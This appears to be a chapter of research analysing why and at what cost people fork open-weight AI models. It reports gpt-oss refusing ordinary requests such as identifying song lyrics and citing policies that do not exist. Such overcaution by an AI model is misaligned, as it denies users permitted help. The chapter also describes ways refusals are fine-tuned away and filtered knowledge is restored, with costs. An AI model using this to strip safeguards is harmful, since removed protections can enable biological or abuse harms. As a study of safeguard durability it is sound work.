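Two prominent open-weight models released in 2025 gave people different reasons to fork them and required very different amounts of computing power. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, avoided subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. It had 671 billion parameters, far too many for a home computer. OpenAI's gpt-oss refused a wide range of requests, and the smaller of its two versions could run on a laptop. A company made the best-known fork of R1 within a month of its release, and a doctoral student published a less restricted version of gpt-oss less than two weeks after it came out.

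### What R1 would not discuss

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025. R1 works through a problem in writing before it answers, and it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 at a much lower cost. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 questions that R1 censored, after discarding any that three American models treated as harmful. R1 openly refused only 2.7% of them and gave the rest a stock answer favourable to China.

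China Media Project (2025) asked R1 in Chinese how many children died in badly built schools in the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake. R1 described how quickly the government had mobilised and how deeply it mourned the victims, much as Chinese media had done at the time.

This means removing R1's restriction takes more work than removing an ordinary refusal. Once a model stops refusing, it can often answer from its existing training, but when a model repeats an official position, someone has to supply a better answer to replace it.

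Running R1 on one's own machine didn't help either, because the censorship was in the weights. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, by contrast, clearly refused only 13 of the same 10,030 questions when Naseh and colleagues ran it themselves, although Alibaba's website for the model was much stricter. Users could therefore avoid most of QwQ's refusals by running it themselves. The count of 13 excludes slanted answers, so QwQ may have been more censored than that figure suggests.

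### Perplexity's fork

Perplexity, an American AI search company, released its fork on 18 February 2025 and named it R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. TestingCatalog reported that anyone could download the weights from Hugging Face or use the model through Perplexity's paid service.

The company described a mainly commercial motive. eWeek quotes it as saying it was "not able to make use of R1's powerful reasoning capabilities" without dealing with the censorship. In one of its examples, R1 was asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price and answered with a statement about reunification. A search company can't easily sell answers like that, though a hobbyist who uses R1 for mathematics might never notice the restriction.

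According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a newsletter article on the release, Perplexity had experts identify about 300 censored topics and gathered 40,000 user questions about them. The company produced a factual answer to each question, with reasoning, and trained R1 on the results. Few individual makers would have as many user questions or the computers needed for the training. Naseh and colleagues think academic researchers lack the resources to train a model of this size.

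In Perplexity's own test of 1,000 sensitive questions, R1 gave censored answers to about 85% and the fork to none. The fork did almost as well as R1 on four tests of language and mathematics, with the largest difference on a school mathematics competition (79.8% against R1's 80.96%). Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, said the company had removed the censorship without harming the model's core reasoning (quoted in Sherwood News).

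Independent tests partly support this. R1 1776 censored none of Naseh and colleagues' 10,030 questions, but its answers were less accurate than R1's. On a sample of 600 questions, two AI judges preferred R1's answer for accuracy 58% and 62.5% of the time. For example, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. R1's answers in this comparison seem to come from tests in which the researchers had already bypassed its censorship. If so, the result suggests that Perplexity's training made the model more likely to discuss these subjects even where it lacked accurate information, not that official answers are more accurate than uncensored ones.

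Outsiders can't check where the errors came from. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* notes that Perplexity did not disclose the sources of its replacement answers. In *Are you considering open-sourcing the training data?*, Hugging Face user Jefeng asked Perplexity to publish the data. Publishing it would also have let others repeat the work on DeepSeek's later models.

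#### The censorship came back

Most people who run large models compress them first by storing each parameter less precisely. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller R1 1776 model with 70 billion parameters. The full-precision version discussed all the politically sensitive topics they tried, but a compressed version refused to discuss ten groups of them, including Tiananmen Square, in wording much like R1's.

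Perplexity had made the same mistake. One of its engineers confirmed to Rager and colleagues that the company had tested the full-precision model but was serving customers a compressed one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

For a large model, then, hardware cost and loss of quality are connected. A user who can't afford the hardware to run the fork at full precision may get back some of the restriction the fork was meant to remove. Rager and colleagues found this in one model with one kind of compression, so it may not be general.

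Even a fork that never refuses a request may keep some of the original model's slant, because slant also comes from the text a model was trained on. Switching to a Western model may not avoid the slant entirely. Research reported by Fortune (2026) suggests that China's controlled media also influence models built elsewhere, though it found no evidence that Beijing had deliberately manipulated those models.

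### Microsoft wanted different rules

On 17 April, Microsoft released its own fork of R1, MAI-DS-R1, through GitHub (2025). Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* page lists about 350,000 training examples on subjects where people had reported bias and 110,000 meant to make the model safer. Microsoft therefore loosened R1's restrictions on certain subjects while tightening its safety restrictions. It reported that the fork answered most of the questions R1 had blocked and outperformed R1 1776.

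This is hard to fit into the example of the club of five, where everyone who leaves wants the same restriction removed. It is closer to Lee and colleagues' model of blockchains, where each person has a preferred rule and joins the chain whose rule is nearest to it. Perplexity's fork was already free to download, so Microsoft could have used it if it had only wanted to remove the political censorship. Making a second fork makes sense if Microsoft wanted different rules from Perplexity's.

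Forking R1 was more like a manufacturer adapting a part than a member leaving a club, because neither company gave up much by doing it. Perplexity kept its customers and published on the same site as DeepSeek, and both companies could still download DeepSeek's later releases.

R1 1776 also attracted less follow-up work than its popularity would suggest. Perplexity's *R1 1776* page on Hugging Face has shown 57,030 downloads in a single month but only 12 compressed versions and 11 further fine-tuned ones. By comparison, 10a Labs' survey counted 73 repackaged copies of the stripped model that a company commissioned from an established maker. 10a Labs reports that this model had 24 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of R1 1776's total. Size is the most likely reason for the difference, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same kinds of copy.

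### OpenAI planned for forks

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people modify and sell the model. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 117 billion parameters for the larger version and 21 billion for the smaller one. OpenAI trained both models to refuse harmful requests and filtered some hazardous biology out of the training data.

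Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers made harmful versions of the larger model and kept them private. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. The modified model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its performance on general tests.

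Wallace and colleagues then gave gpt-oss further training in biology and cybersecurity. It still fell short of what OpenAI calls "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices real help in creating known threats. On most biology tests, it roughly matched or slightly beat the best existing open-weight models. Those models didn't get the same extra training, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added.

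Three outside reviewers checked the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. The conclusion is still open to doubt. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt saw about a 25% chance that people would later judge the larger model to have been "High" risk, though Greenblatt thought releasing it made the world safer on balance.

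In Buchanan and Faith's model of secession, rulers who know that people can leave treat them better so that they stay. OpenAI instead assumed that people would fork gpt-oss, and asked whether it could accept the result. Once a developer decides it can accept the worst likely fork, the threat of a fork gives it little reason to relax its restrictions.

The threat may even have made the rules stricter. On OpenAI's harder set of test conversations, the larger gpt-oss avoided unsafe answers more often than the closed model o4-mini in nine of 11 categories. Mowshowitz thinks this makes sense, because when users have more ways to attack a model's defences, the developer has to make those defences more annoying or give up on them. His reasoning contradicts the prediction that rule-makers soften a restriction when people can easily leave. But OpenAI may have improved its training since o4-mini, so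 the comparison doesn't establish why gpt-oss was stricter.

### What users complained about

Users noticed the strictness of gpt-oss at once. VentureBeat reported that the larger model complied with fewer than 40% of requests on SpeechMap, a test that includes politically sensitive and otherwise disallowed requests. That put it near the bottom of comparable open-weight models. One user quoted by Mowshowitz couldn't get gpt-oss to identify the lyrics of "Gangsta's Paradise". A commenter on Mowshowitz's post added that the model's refusals sometimes cited policies that didn't exist.

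Many complaints had nothing to do with refusals, though. Users told VentureBeat's reporter or wrote online that gpt-oss had poor world knowledge and produced bad writing, and one found an equation in a poem it generated. Removing refusals would not fix these problems, so someone unhappy with gpt-oss for several reasons might do better to choose a different model than to fork it.

In *This model's censorship is insane*, a Hugging Face discussion about a DeepSeek model, one user told the critics to stop complaining because they could use gpt-oss. Another called gpt-oss "utterly paranoid" for refusing even jokes about politics. Each model was an alternative for some people who disliked the other's restrictions. When models with different restrictions are free, a count of forks will miss many people who switch models instead.

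### A less restricted version within two weeks

Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech who also worked at Meta, released a modified version of the smaller gpt-oss less than two weeks after OpenAI's release. VentureBeat reported that the training took four days on eight Nvidia H200 chips, or 768 chip-hours. OpenAI used roughly 210,000 chip-hours on slightly older chips to train the original, so Morris used less than 0.5% as much computing time. Cost estimates for gpt-oss that Mowshowitz collected imply that the older chips rented for $2 to $4 an hour each. At those rates, Morris's final training run would have cost about $1,500 to $3,100.

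The new version answered requests that the original refused, including some about illegal activities. It could still reason when used in OpenAI's original format, but less well, and it sometimes went back to behaving like a polite assistant.

This loss of quality is weak evidence of how much quality a model loses when only its refusals are removed, because Morris also deliberately removed the habit of reasoning to recover something like a base model for research. Wallace and colleagues kept the model's abilities almost intact, but they had OpenAI's own training system. An ordinary developer making a fork would probably get results somewhere between the two.

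It is also unclear whether Morris was protesting against OpenAI's rules. Some researchers value base models because they produce more varied text and show what a model has memorised. Morris's version, for instance, reproduced passages from three of the six books he tried. Someone counting forks would treat this one as evidence of a burdensome restriction, although Morris might have done the same with a model that refused very little.

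#### Is gpt-oss stripped unusually often?

If people fork a model more when its restrictions are more burdensome, stripped versions should make up a larger share of derivatives for gpt-oss than for a more permissive model of similar size. No published figures settle this. 10a Labs' report gives neither the number of stripped gpt-oss models nor the total number of gpt-oss derivatives, so the share can't be calculated from it.

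A researcher could collect both numbers from Hugging Face, for gpt-oss and for other models of about 20 to 30 billion parameters from the same months. The sample would need to be reasonably large. Suppose makers act independently and 3% of a permissive model's derivatives are stripped versions. At the same rate, 300 derivatives of gpt-oss would include about nine stripped versions. Finding 12 would be very weak evidence of a higher rate, but 16 or more would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

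Even a clear difference could have another cause, as with Qwen and Llama. If gpt-oss's weak writing and general knowledge discouraged people from adapting it for ordinary purposes, versions with the safety restrictions removed would make up a larger share of its adaptations, even if people minded its refusals no more than other models'.

### The price of size

The table shows how much memory the weights of four models need if compressed about as much as OpenAI compressed gpt-oss. The figures for the two larger models are calculated from their parameter counts. Running a model takes some additional memory, and training it usually takes far more.

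| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | Minimum hardware to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 14 GB | A home computer with 16 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 65 GB | One 80 GB data-centre card |
| R1 1776 | 671 billion | About 360 GB | Five such cards |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | About 530 GB | Seven such cards |

At the full precision at which Perplexity published it, R1 1776 needs about 1,340 GB, or 17 cards.

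Kimi K2, a Chinese model that has a trillion parameters according to Mowshowitz, is too large to run on most home computers. Renting the seven cards needed to hold its weights continuously would cost roughly $10,000 to $20,000 a month, at $2 to $4 an hour per card. A company can afford that. A hobbyist could rent the cards for an evening, but would have to pay again for every later session.

The three counts of stripped models on Hugging Face end by early March 2026, so they can't show whether people have stripped the largest models released since. One well-funded maker would be enough to do it, but that wouldn't mean many people could use the result.

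Anyone can download the weights of a very large fork, but most people would probably have to share a working copy, like the members of Buchanan's swimming club. If 1,000 subscribers split a bill of $20,000 a month, each pays $20, and the owner can shut out anyone who doesn't pay. For most people, then, a working copy is a club good, and they can use it only as long as somebody keeps running it.

Microsoft's fork of R1 illustrates the risk. OpenRouter connects users with companies that run models for them, and its *Microsoft AI* page shows that no provider has served the fork there since 12 December 2025, eight months after its release. The weights still worked, but anyone who had relied on OpenRouter had to find another host or use their own hardware. Large forks are less permanent than small ones because they depend more on hosting services, which need upkeep even though a finished model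 does not.

### Which costs mattered

The largest costs of forking R1 were good replacement answers and hardware. These costs kept most individuals from forking the full model, and the firms that forked it had money and a product to sell. This supports the prediction that forks are rarer when removing restrictions is expensive, and the best-shot argument that a fork depends on whoever wants it most. Once a search company found that it could not use R1 as it was, the average user's annoyance with the model hardly mattered.

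Hardware and computing were not much of an obstacle to forking gpt-oss, at least for the smaller version. The main drawback was lost quality, which depended on the fork maker's skill and aims. The first reported fork appeared quickly, which fits the prediction that communities fork when restrictions are easy to remove, but there is no count of derivatives to test whether heavier restrictions lead to more forks. The release is weak evidence against the idea that developers become more lenient when users can easily leave.

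The two releases differ in too many ways for the contrast to show how much size alone matters. R1 was larger than gpt-oss and removing its restriction required new answers, though both came out before the automated removal tool of November 2025. DeepSeek also trained models of 70 billion parameters or fewer to imitate R1, and these offer a better test. Some of them have much the same political restrictions as R1. If size is the main obstacle, individuals should have removed the restrictions from these models far more often than from the full R1.

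## Restrictions made by leaving material out of training data

Perplexity had to supply factual answers in place of the official ones to remove the political censorship from DeepSeek-R1. Developers can make people who fork a model supply far more by omitting material from the training data, since nobody can uncover an ability that the model never learned.

Removing refusals takes much the same work on every model, which is why one tool could automate it. Adding missing knowledge takes different material for each subject, although anyone who has collected that material can reuse it on later models. An omission can also be harder to recognise than a refusal, which shows users that somebody has restricted the model. A model that lacks knowledge may just give poor answers, and users may conclude that it is a poor model.

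### What Stable Diffusion 2.0 left out

The best-known dispute over omitted data is about Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open-weight image generator that Stability AI released in November 2022. The company trained this version from scratch on part of LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of captioned images, after using an automatic classifier to remove pornography. The model's page on Hugging Face lists a cut-off of 0.1, so the filter discarded an image if the classifier rated it at least 10% likely to be explicit.

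Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, said the aim was to protect against child abuse, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. ("NSFW", or "not safe for work", usually means sexual.) He argued that an open model could not include both images of children and sexual images, so the company had to remove one.

Users objected for several reasons. Creative Bloq quotes one who wrote, "They have nerfed the model", meaning the company had weakened it. Another thought end users should decide whether to make sexual images. A third said the filter reacted to "every other classical painting", a complaint more about its accuracy than its purpose.

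Many users also found that they could no longer imitate particular artists, and some suspected Stability AI of removing those artists' work. Mostaque denied this. Fortune (2022) reports that the filter caused the loss of sexual content, while the loss of artists' styles came from the way the new version encoded data. Version 2.0 had a new text encoder, the component that turns a written prompt into numbers that guide the image. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had trained the old encoder on undisclosed data that included many artists and celebrities, and the new encoder's training data included far fewer. The loss of artists' styles, which some users took for censorship, was therefore a side effect of replacing the encoder.

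### Keeping the old version

Anyone who disliked version 2.0 could keep using version 1.5. This is a form of exit that doesn't require a fork, and the example of the club of five can include it.

Suppose all five members already have an old version of a model, and the developer releases a new one that is better but has a restriction. They keep one another's company whichever version they use. Each member can accept the restriction and bear its burden, r. They can keep the old version and miss the improvement, g. Or they can restore the missing ability at a cost of c. Each will choose whatever costs least, so a member acting alone loses

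min(r, g, c)

If the restriction is a refusal that costs 0.5 to remove, A, B, C and D all prefer a fork of the new version. If it is an omission that costs 20 to repair, nobody would pay for the repair alone. The table shows what happens in that case.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of the restriction | 12 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Choice if the improvement is worth 4 | Old version | Old version | Old version | New version | New version |
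| Gain from a free fork | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Choice if the improvement is worth 8 | Old version | Old version | New version | New version | New version |
| Gain from a free fork | 8 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

When the improvement is worth 4, three of the five members reject the restriction, but a count of forks would show none.

The old version also reduces what people will pay for a fork. Without it, A, B, C and D would together gain 31 from a fork, enough to justify sharing a cost of 20. When they can use the old version instead, they gain only 15, which is less than the cost.

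The old version becomes a worse substitute as the developer's models improve. Once the improvement is worth 8, C accepts the restriction, but the combined gain from a fork rises to 26, which is more than the fork costs. Forks that repair an omission should therefore tend to appear late, when the last unrestricted version is outdated, while forks that remove refusals cost so little that they can appear within days.

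#### Did people stay with version 1.5?

Many users are said to have stayed with version 1.5, but there seem to be no published figures for how many. Download counts would be a poor guide because someone who keeps a file doesn't have to download it again. Choksi and colleagues found a persistent community around version 1-4, which is even older, in data that run to two years after version 2.0 came out. This is some indirect evidence that people kept using the early versions. However, the finding concerns discussion, and people may have kept discussing version 1-4 partly because it was so well known.

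Users who stayed with version 1.5 may not have minded the filter. Willison (2022) noted that many prompt-writing tricks had stopped working because of the new text encoder. Someone who had spent months learning those tricks, or who relied on other people's prompts, had a reason to keep version 1.5 even if they never made sexual images. In club theory's terms, some of the benefit of other users' company was tied to the old version, because their shared knowledge worked best with it.

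### A looser filter

Stability AI released version 2.1 on 7 December 2022. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company explained that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people" in the training data. Users had to work harder to get good pictures of people, clothed or not. The company wrote, "We listened to our users and adjusted the filters."

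Stability AI raised the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.98, according to a model page on Hugging Face, so the filter now discarded only images that the classifier was almost certain were explicit. It then trained one version of the existing model for another 220,000 steps, about 16% of the 1.4 million in the original training. Part of the original training used smaller images, which take less computing, so the extra training probably took somewhat more than 16% of the original computing. This is a rare indication of what it costs to put omitted material back, although Stability AI already had the images and the computers.

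Voice appears to have worked in this case. Users complained, and within weeks Stability AI relaxed the rule and said it had listened to them. By comparison, Elastic and Redis each took more than a year to loosen their software licences. Stability AI's users had a credible way to leave because they already had version 1.5, and the company had customers to lose because it ran its own image service, DreamStudio.

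But Stability AI conceded much less than its announcement might suggest. The new filter still removed adult content, and the company described the change as a way to reduce false positives. The change satisfied people who had objected that the old filter made the model worse at depicting people, but not those who wanted to make sexual images. The old filter had also damaged Stability AI's product, so the company might have corrected it even without complaints.

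Even good adoption figures for version 2.1 would not show whether the filter or the new text encoder had been the main thing putting people off. Version 2.1 loosened the filter but kept the encoder, so a rise in upgrades could have pointed to the filter. But Stability AI said that version 2.1 also brought back many of the old prompts, which could have increased upgrades too.

### An attempt to build a replacement

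The Decoder reports that a group devoted to sexual images planned to abandon Stable Diffusion and raise money for unrestricted models. Its moderator complained that company rules prevented image models from becoming useful tools for artists.

The group launched a Kickstarter campaign. It said that $25,000 would pay to train a model on 75 million images, according to GAMINGbible's *AI generated porn project banned from Kickstarter*. Game World Observer reports that 867 people pledged more than $56,000, an average of about $65 each. Kickstarter then suspended the campaign. 80 Level describes pressure from people who feared that the project would threaten artists' careers and produce pornography of people without their consent. Kickstarter said that backers would get their money back.

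The $25,000 target was more than 100 times the amount, under $200, that a team had spent to remove most of the protections from a large language model. The comparison is loose because the models are of different kinds and the $25,000 comes from a fundraising pitch, but it shows the scale of cost at which a maker has to start asking other people for money.

These backers pledged more than twice what the group had asked for, although theory suggests that groups often fail to pay for something everyone can use once it exists. Some may not have cared about the filter, since the campaign also promised better human anatomy and fairer representation of different races and genders. The project found support despite its stated cost, but Kickstarter blocked the campaign. Someone who needs $200 can spend their own money, while raising $25,000 from strangers usually means going through a company that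 can refuse. A higher exit cost therefore gives outsiders more chances to block a fork.

Stability AI did not expect the omission to be permanent. Mostaque said that adding content to a trained model was much easier than removing it, and told critics that they could add sexual material themselves. The company would supply a base model, and users would add what they wanted. On this view, the filter was mainly a way to make users, rather than the company, responsible for adding the material.

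### *Deep Ignorance*

Developers of language models omit data for a different reason. They worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that anyone with the model's weights could remove its refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether leaving text about the subject out of the training data would make a model safer to release.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model learned from unfiltered text. For the others, they removed documents about areas of biology that could have both harmful and peaceful uses. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. A gentler filter checked suspect documents more carefully and removed about 5% from the final stage. Filtering used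 less than 1% as much computing as training. The researchers measured the result with harmless questions that test related knowledge.

On one version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, so the filtering did not visibly make them worse for other users.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on relevant text. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards that developers can add after training. Training on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid those added safeguards but did not bring back the omitted knowledge. A person who adapts a fork to some innocent purpose can therefore weaken its refusals by accident, but is unlikely to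 restore omitted knowledge.

The results have limits, most of which the researchers point out. The models were fairly weak for their size and had not been trained as chatbots, and multiple-choice questions are a rough measure of dangerous ability. Other attacks might have worked better. The filtered models could also answer questions well when given the relevant text, so a user who has the right documents may not need to retrain the model. An added safeguard helped with that problem, but none of the defences withstood retraining combined with access to the text.

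O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering does less to prevent toxic language because being toxic requires no precise knowledge, whereas scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents.

#### The cost of the missing data

The 305 million tokens of retraining that the models resisted equal only about 0.06% of the amount used in their original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such retraining run would cost about $50 in computing. The estimate assumes that the person doing the retraining already has suitable data and knows how to train a model.

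O'Brien and colleagues expected data to be the main obstacle. The collection of documents they used, along with related material and tests, had cost its makers more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material might take more expertise to assemble. If they are right, almost all of the exit cost comes from collecting data rather than from computing.

Once somebody publishes a good collection of data on an omitted subject, the next person pays only for the computing. The best-shot argument therefore applies to data as well as to forks. A safeguard that depends on missing material lasts only until the most determined person makes that material available. Such a safeguard will last longer for subjects where experts are few and careful than for subjects such as nudity, where anyone can find millions of examples.

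### Later experiments

Studies published in 2026 agree that filtering makes models ignorant, but differ on how hard the ignorance is to undo.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They compared removing individual words and phrases from the training text with the usual approach of removing whole documents. With words and phrases removed, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about one-thirtieth of the computing.

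Those figures describe how little the models knew, not how hard the filtering was to undo. When Rathi and Radford retrained the models on medical text, they needed 13 times as much text to undo the word-by-word filter as to undo a leading unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as much to undo the document filter. That 1.5-fold advantage is much smaller than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered whole documents.

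Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found document filtering weaker still. A filtered model with about a billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one. When they also actively suppressed medical knowledge throughout the original training, the model needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many. Adding suppression only tripled the number of tokens needed in their smallest model, which had 113 million parameters, so the method may work even better in larger models.

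Even so, 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of that model's training data. The gap between this figure and the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance* is probably due partly to how the researchers defined recovery. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical text, and a model may learn the style of a subject before it can answer questions about it.

Maiwald and colleagues tested models that work with proteins instead of language. Restoring what a filter had removed cost less than $80 in computing, even for their largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. A model four to five times as large took roughly three to six times as much computing to restore. If that pattern continued, restoring a model 100 times as large as their biggest would cost around $8,000. Few hobbyists would spend that casually, but a small company or a crowdfunding campaign like the one for the image model could.

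Filtering can also fail from the start. Casper and colleagues note that tests found one form of it ineffective in gpt-oss. They add that developers seldom disclose how much data they removed, which makes it hard to tell why some filters work better than others.

In a statement on research priorities, more than 100 contributors (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) call filtering training data "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". They are probably right, but the other safeguards often cost almost nothing to remove.

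### Refusals trained to resist change

Researchers have also tried to make refusals and unlearning last by training models to resist later changes. If this worked, developers could create a high exit cost, as leaving material out of the training data does, without training a new model from scratch.

Such defences have not worked well so far. People who propose them often report that the defences withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers test them, even the best hold for only several hundred training steps, and many fail within dozens. The 2026 statement on research priorities repeats that assessment. Defences that hold for longer usually make the model less knowledgeable or less fluent.

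A defence that makes restrictions harder to remove discourages forks, but if it also makes the official model worse, it gives more people a reason to leave. They may switch to another model instead of forking. Filtering has an advantage here because *Deep Ignorance* found that it caused no general loss of ability.

### Prevented, delayed or sent elsewhere

Filtering the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 did not stop people from making sexual images with open models. They could still use version 1.5, which the filter did not affect, and some were ready to pay for a new model. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic images of child sexual abuse, the harm Mostaque wanted to prevent. They don't break this finding down by version, so it doesn't show whether version 2.0 was safer.

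The effect of omissions is hard to judge from later image models. Stable Diffusion 3, released in 2024, is an obvious comparison, but a dispute over its licence also affected how people received it. Nobody seems to have published counts of community versions grouped by what developers left out of the original models' training data. A study of this kind would need to compare models of similar quality and age, and count new work based on older versions as well as forks of the latest one.

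For language models, a lack of forks would be hard to interpret because developers mostly omit knowledge that few of their users want. Sex and fiction, the most common specific purposes in Lin and colleagues' survey, don't require knowledge of dangerous biology. If few forks that restore such knowledge appear, the reason may be that restoring it is expensive, that few people want it, or that those who do keep their work private. The image case is more informative because the filter removed something many people wanted. The higher exit cost mainly led users to choose an older model, and it may have delayed a replacement.

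Leaving material out would be more effective if every developer left out the same material, because users could not get around the restriction by switching to a rival's model. Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers share filters that remove abuse images and instructions for biological weapons, since filters are easy to share and no developer benefits from having this material in its data. Older models would still be available, but people who relied on them would fall further behind with each new release.

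## Usage restrictions in model licences

A licence restricts use without changing the model, unlike an omission from the training data. The developer claims rights in the weights and lets others copy and use them as long as they follow its terms. Anyone who breaks the terms loses that permission, and the developer can sue.

### Licences that ban uses

Responsible AI Licences (RAILs), which date from 2018, limit what people may use a program for, unlike traditional open-source licences. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) argued that RAILs could make ethical guidelines legally enforceable and let developers and data suppliers decide how others may reuse their work. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) report that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted one by the end of 2023, and give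 Llama 2, BLOOM and Stable Diffusion as examples. They warn that too many different wordings confuse users, although some fields, such as medicine, may need their own wording.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) compares the policies of five model families. All five ban causing harm, breaking the law and deceiving people, but they differ in other ways.

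| Model | Where the restrictions are | Some further bans | What a breach can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | A use policy within the licence | Failure to disclose | Termination of the licence |
| Gemma | A policy within the terms of use | Sexually explicit content | Restricted use |
| DeepSeek | The licence agreement | Military use | Restricted use |
| Qwen | A separate policy that the model cards don't mention | High-risk uses | Warnings or removal |
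| Stable Diffusion | A RAIL | Some medical and legal uses | Restricted use |

Qwen's weights come under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't ban any uses. Qwen is one of the model families that people most often strip of safety restrictions, so many of them had no licence limits on use to escape.

Many licences that ban certain uses also require people who share the model to pass the terms on, so that the ban binds later recipients too. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who distributes the model or a derivative to give each recipient a copy of the agreement.

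Developers may struggle to enforce these restrictions because they can't monitor downloaded copies. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) argues that developers need better ways to find out whether people follow them. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights, since a training process sets their values. If it doesn't, the licence may be only a contract, which would be hard to enforce against someone who got the model from a re-upload and never agreed to it.

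### How often the terms disappear

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from training data to models to applications. They collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models, selected 9,112 popular models, and searched GitHub for Python programs that named them. They analysed the code to check that each program loaded the model, which left 6,999 models and about 136,000 repositories.

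Under the study's rules, 35.5% of the links between a model and an application broke the model's licence. In 85% of these conflicts, the model had a specialised AI licence and the application had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of links from a model with an AI licence led to an application that also had one.

The violation rate depends heavily on how one reads the licences. It falls to 3.2% under a compatibility table from the European Commission and to 1.1% under one from an earlier study. Jewitt and colleagues argue that such tables leave out the duty to pass on an AI licence's terms.

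But an application often contains only a few lines of code that fetch the weights from Hugging Face. Its licence covers that code, and anyone who runs it still downloads the model from a page that can display the original terms. The developer may have left out those terms without trying to replace them. The same team found that 81.5% of repositories that use closed models through a paid service also have permissive licences. Few of those developers can have thought they were changing the service's terms.

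The licence label matters more when someone alters a model and publishes the new weights. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of original and altered models on Hugging Face and found different licences in 15% of them. This average includes originals with permissive licences, which have few terms to lose and make up more than 60% of the licences reported on the site. If 60% of the pairs had a permissively licensed original and none of those pairs showed a change of licence, the rate for the other pairs would be about 37%.

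To see which way the licence changes went, the researchers ranked the 20 most common licences so that as many changes as possible went from an earlier licence to a later one. The best ranking fit 84% of the changes, compared with roughly half if the changes had been random. Gemma's licence came first, followed by two of Llama's, and people who replaced Gemma's most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which are both permissive. However, the ranking does not measure strictness exactly, because MIT comes before the stricter licences of BLOOM and Llama 3.3. The share of changes that loosened the terms could therefore be higher or lower than 84%.

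### Removal or neglect?

Removing a licence term counts as exit only when it is deliberate, because a person who removes a term they object to is rejecting one of the club's rules. Someone who forgets to copy the term may not object to it, or even know it exists. A count of licences does not distinguish between the two cases.

Compliance with terms that hardly anyone would object to gives one estimate of neglect. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 mainly require people to include the licence text and keep the copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that 95.8% of models with permissive labels lacked the full licence text. Even when a model had both the text and a notice, only 5.75% of applications kept the notice. These developers knew how licences work, since 74% of the applications had complete paperwork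 for their own code.

About 94% of applications therefore lose a harmless notice, while more than 99% lose the terms of an AI licence. The gap of about five percentage points suggests that neglect could account for nearly all the losses, but the two studies measured different things, so the gap does not estimate how many losses are due to protest.

A "copyleft" licence can require developers to publish their own work on the same terms, which may burden a business more than passing on a list of banned uses. Yet 25.3% of the links from copyleft models led to copyleft applications, compared with 0.4% for AI licences. If people dropped terms because they were a burden, copyleft terms should have disappeared more often. However, some developers choose copyleft because they believe in it, and it is also much older and better known.

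One set of speech models for Central Kurdish builds on a model whose code had an MIT licence but whose weights were for non-commercial use only. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that the new models inherited this restriction, but neither the model card nor the dataset card mentions it. A Kurdish company that used the models commercially could easily violate it without knowing.

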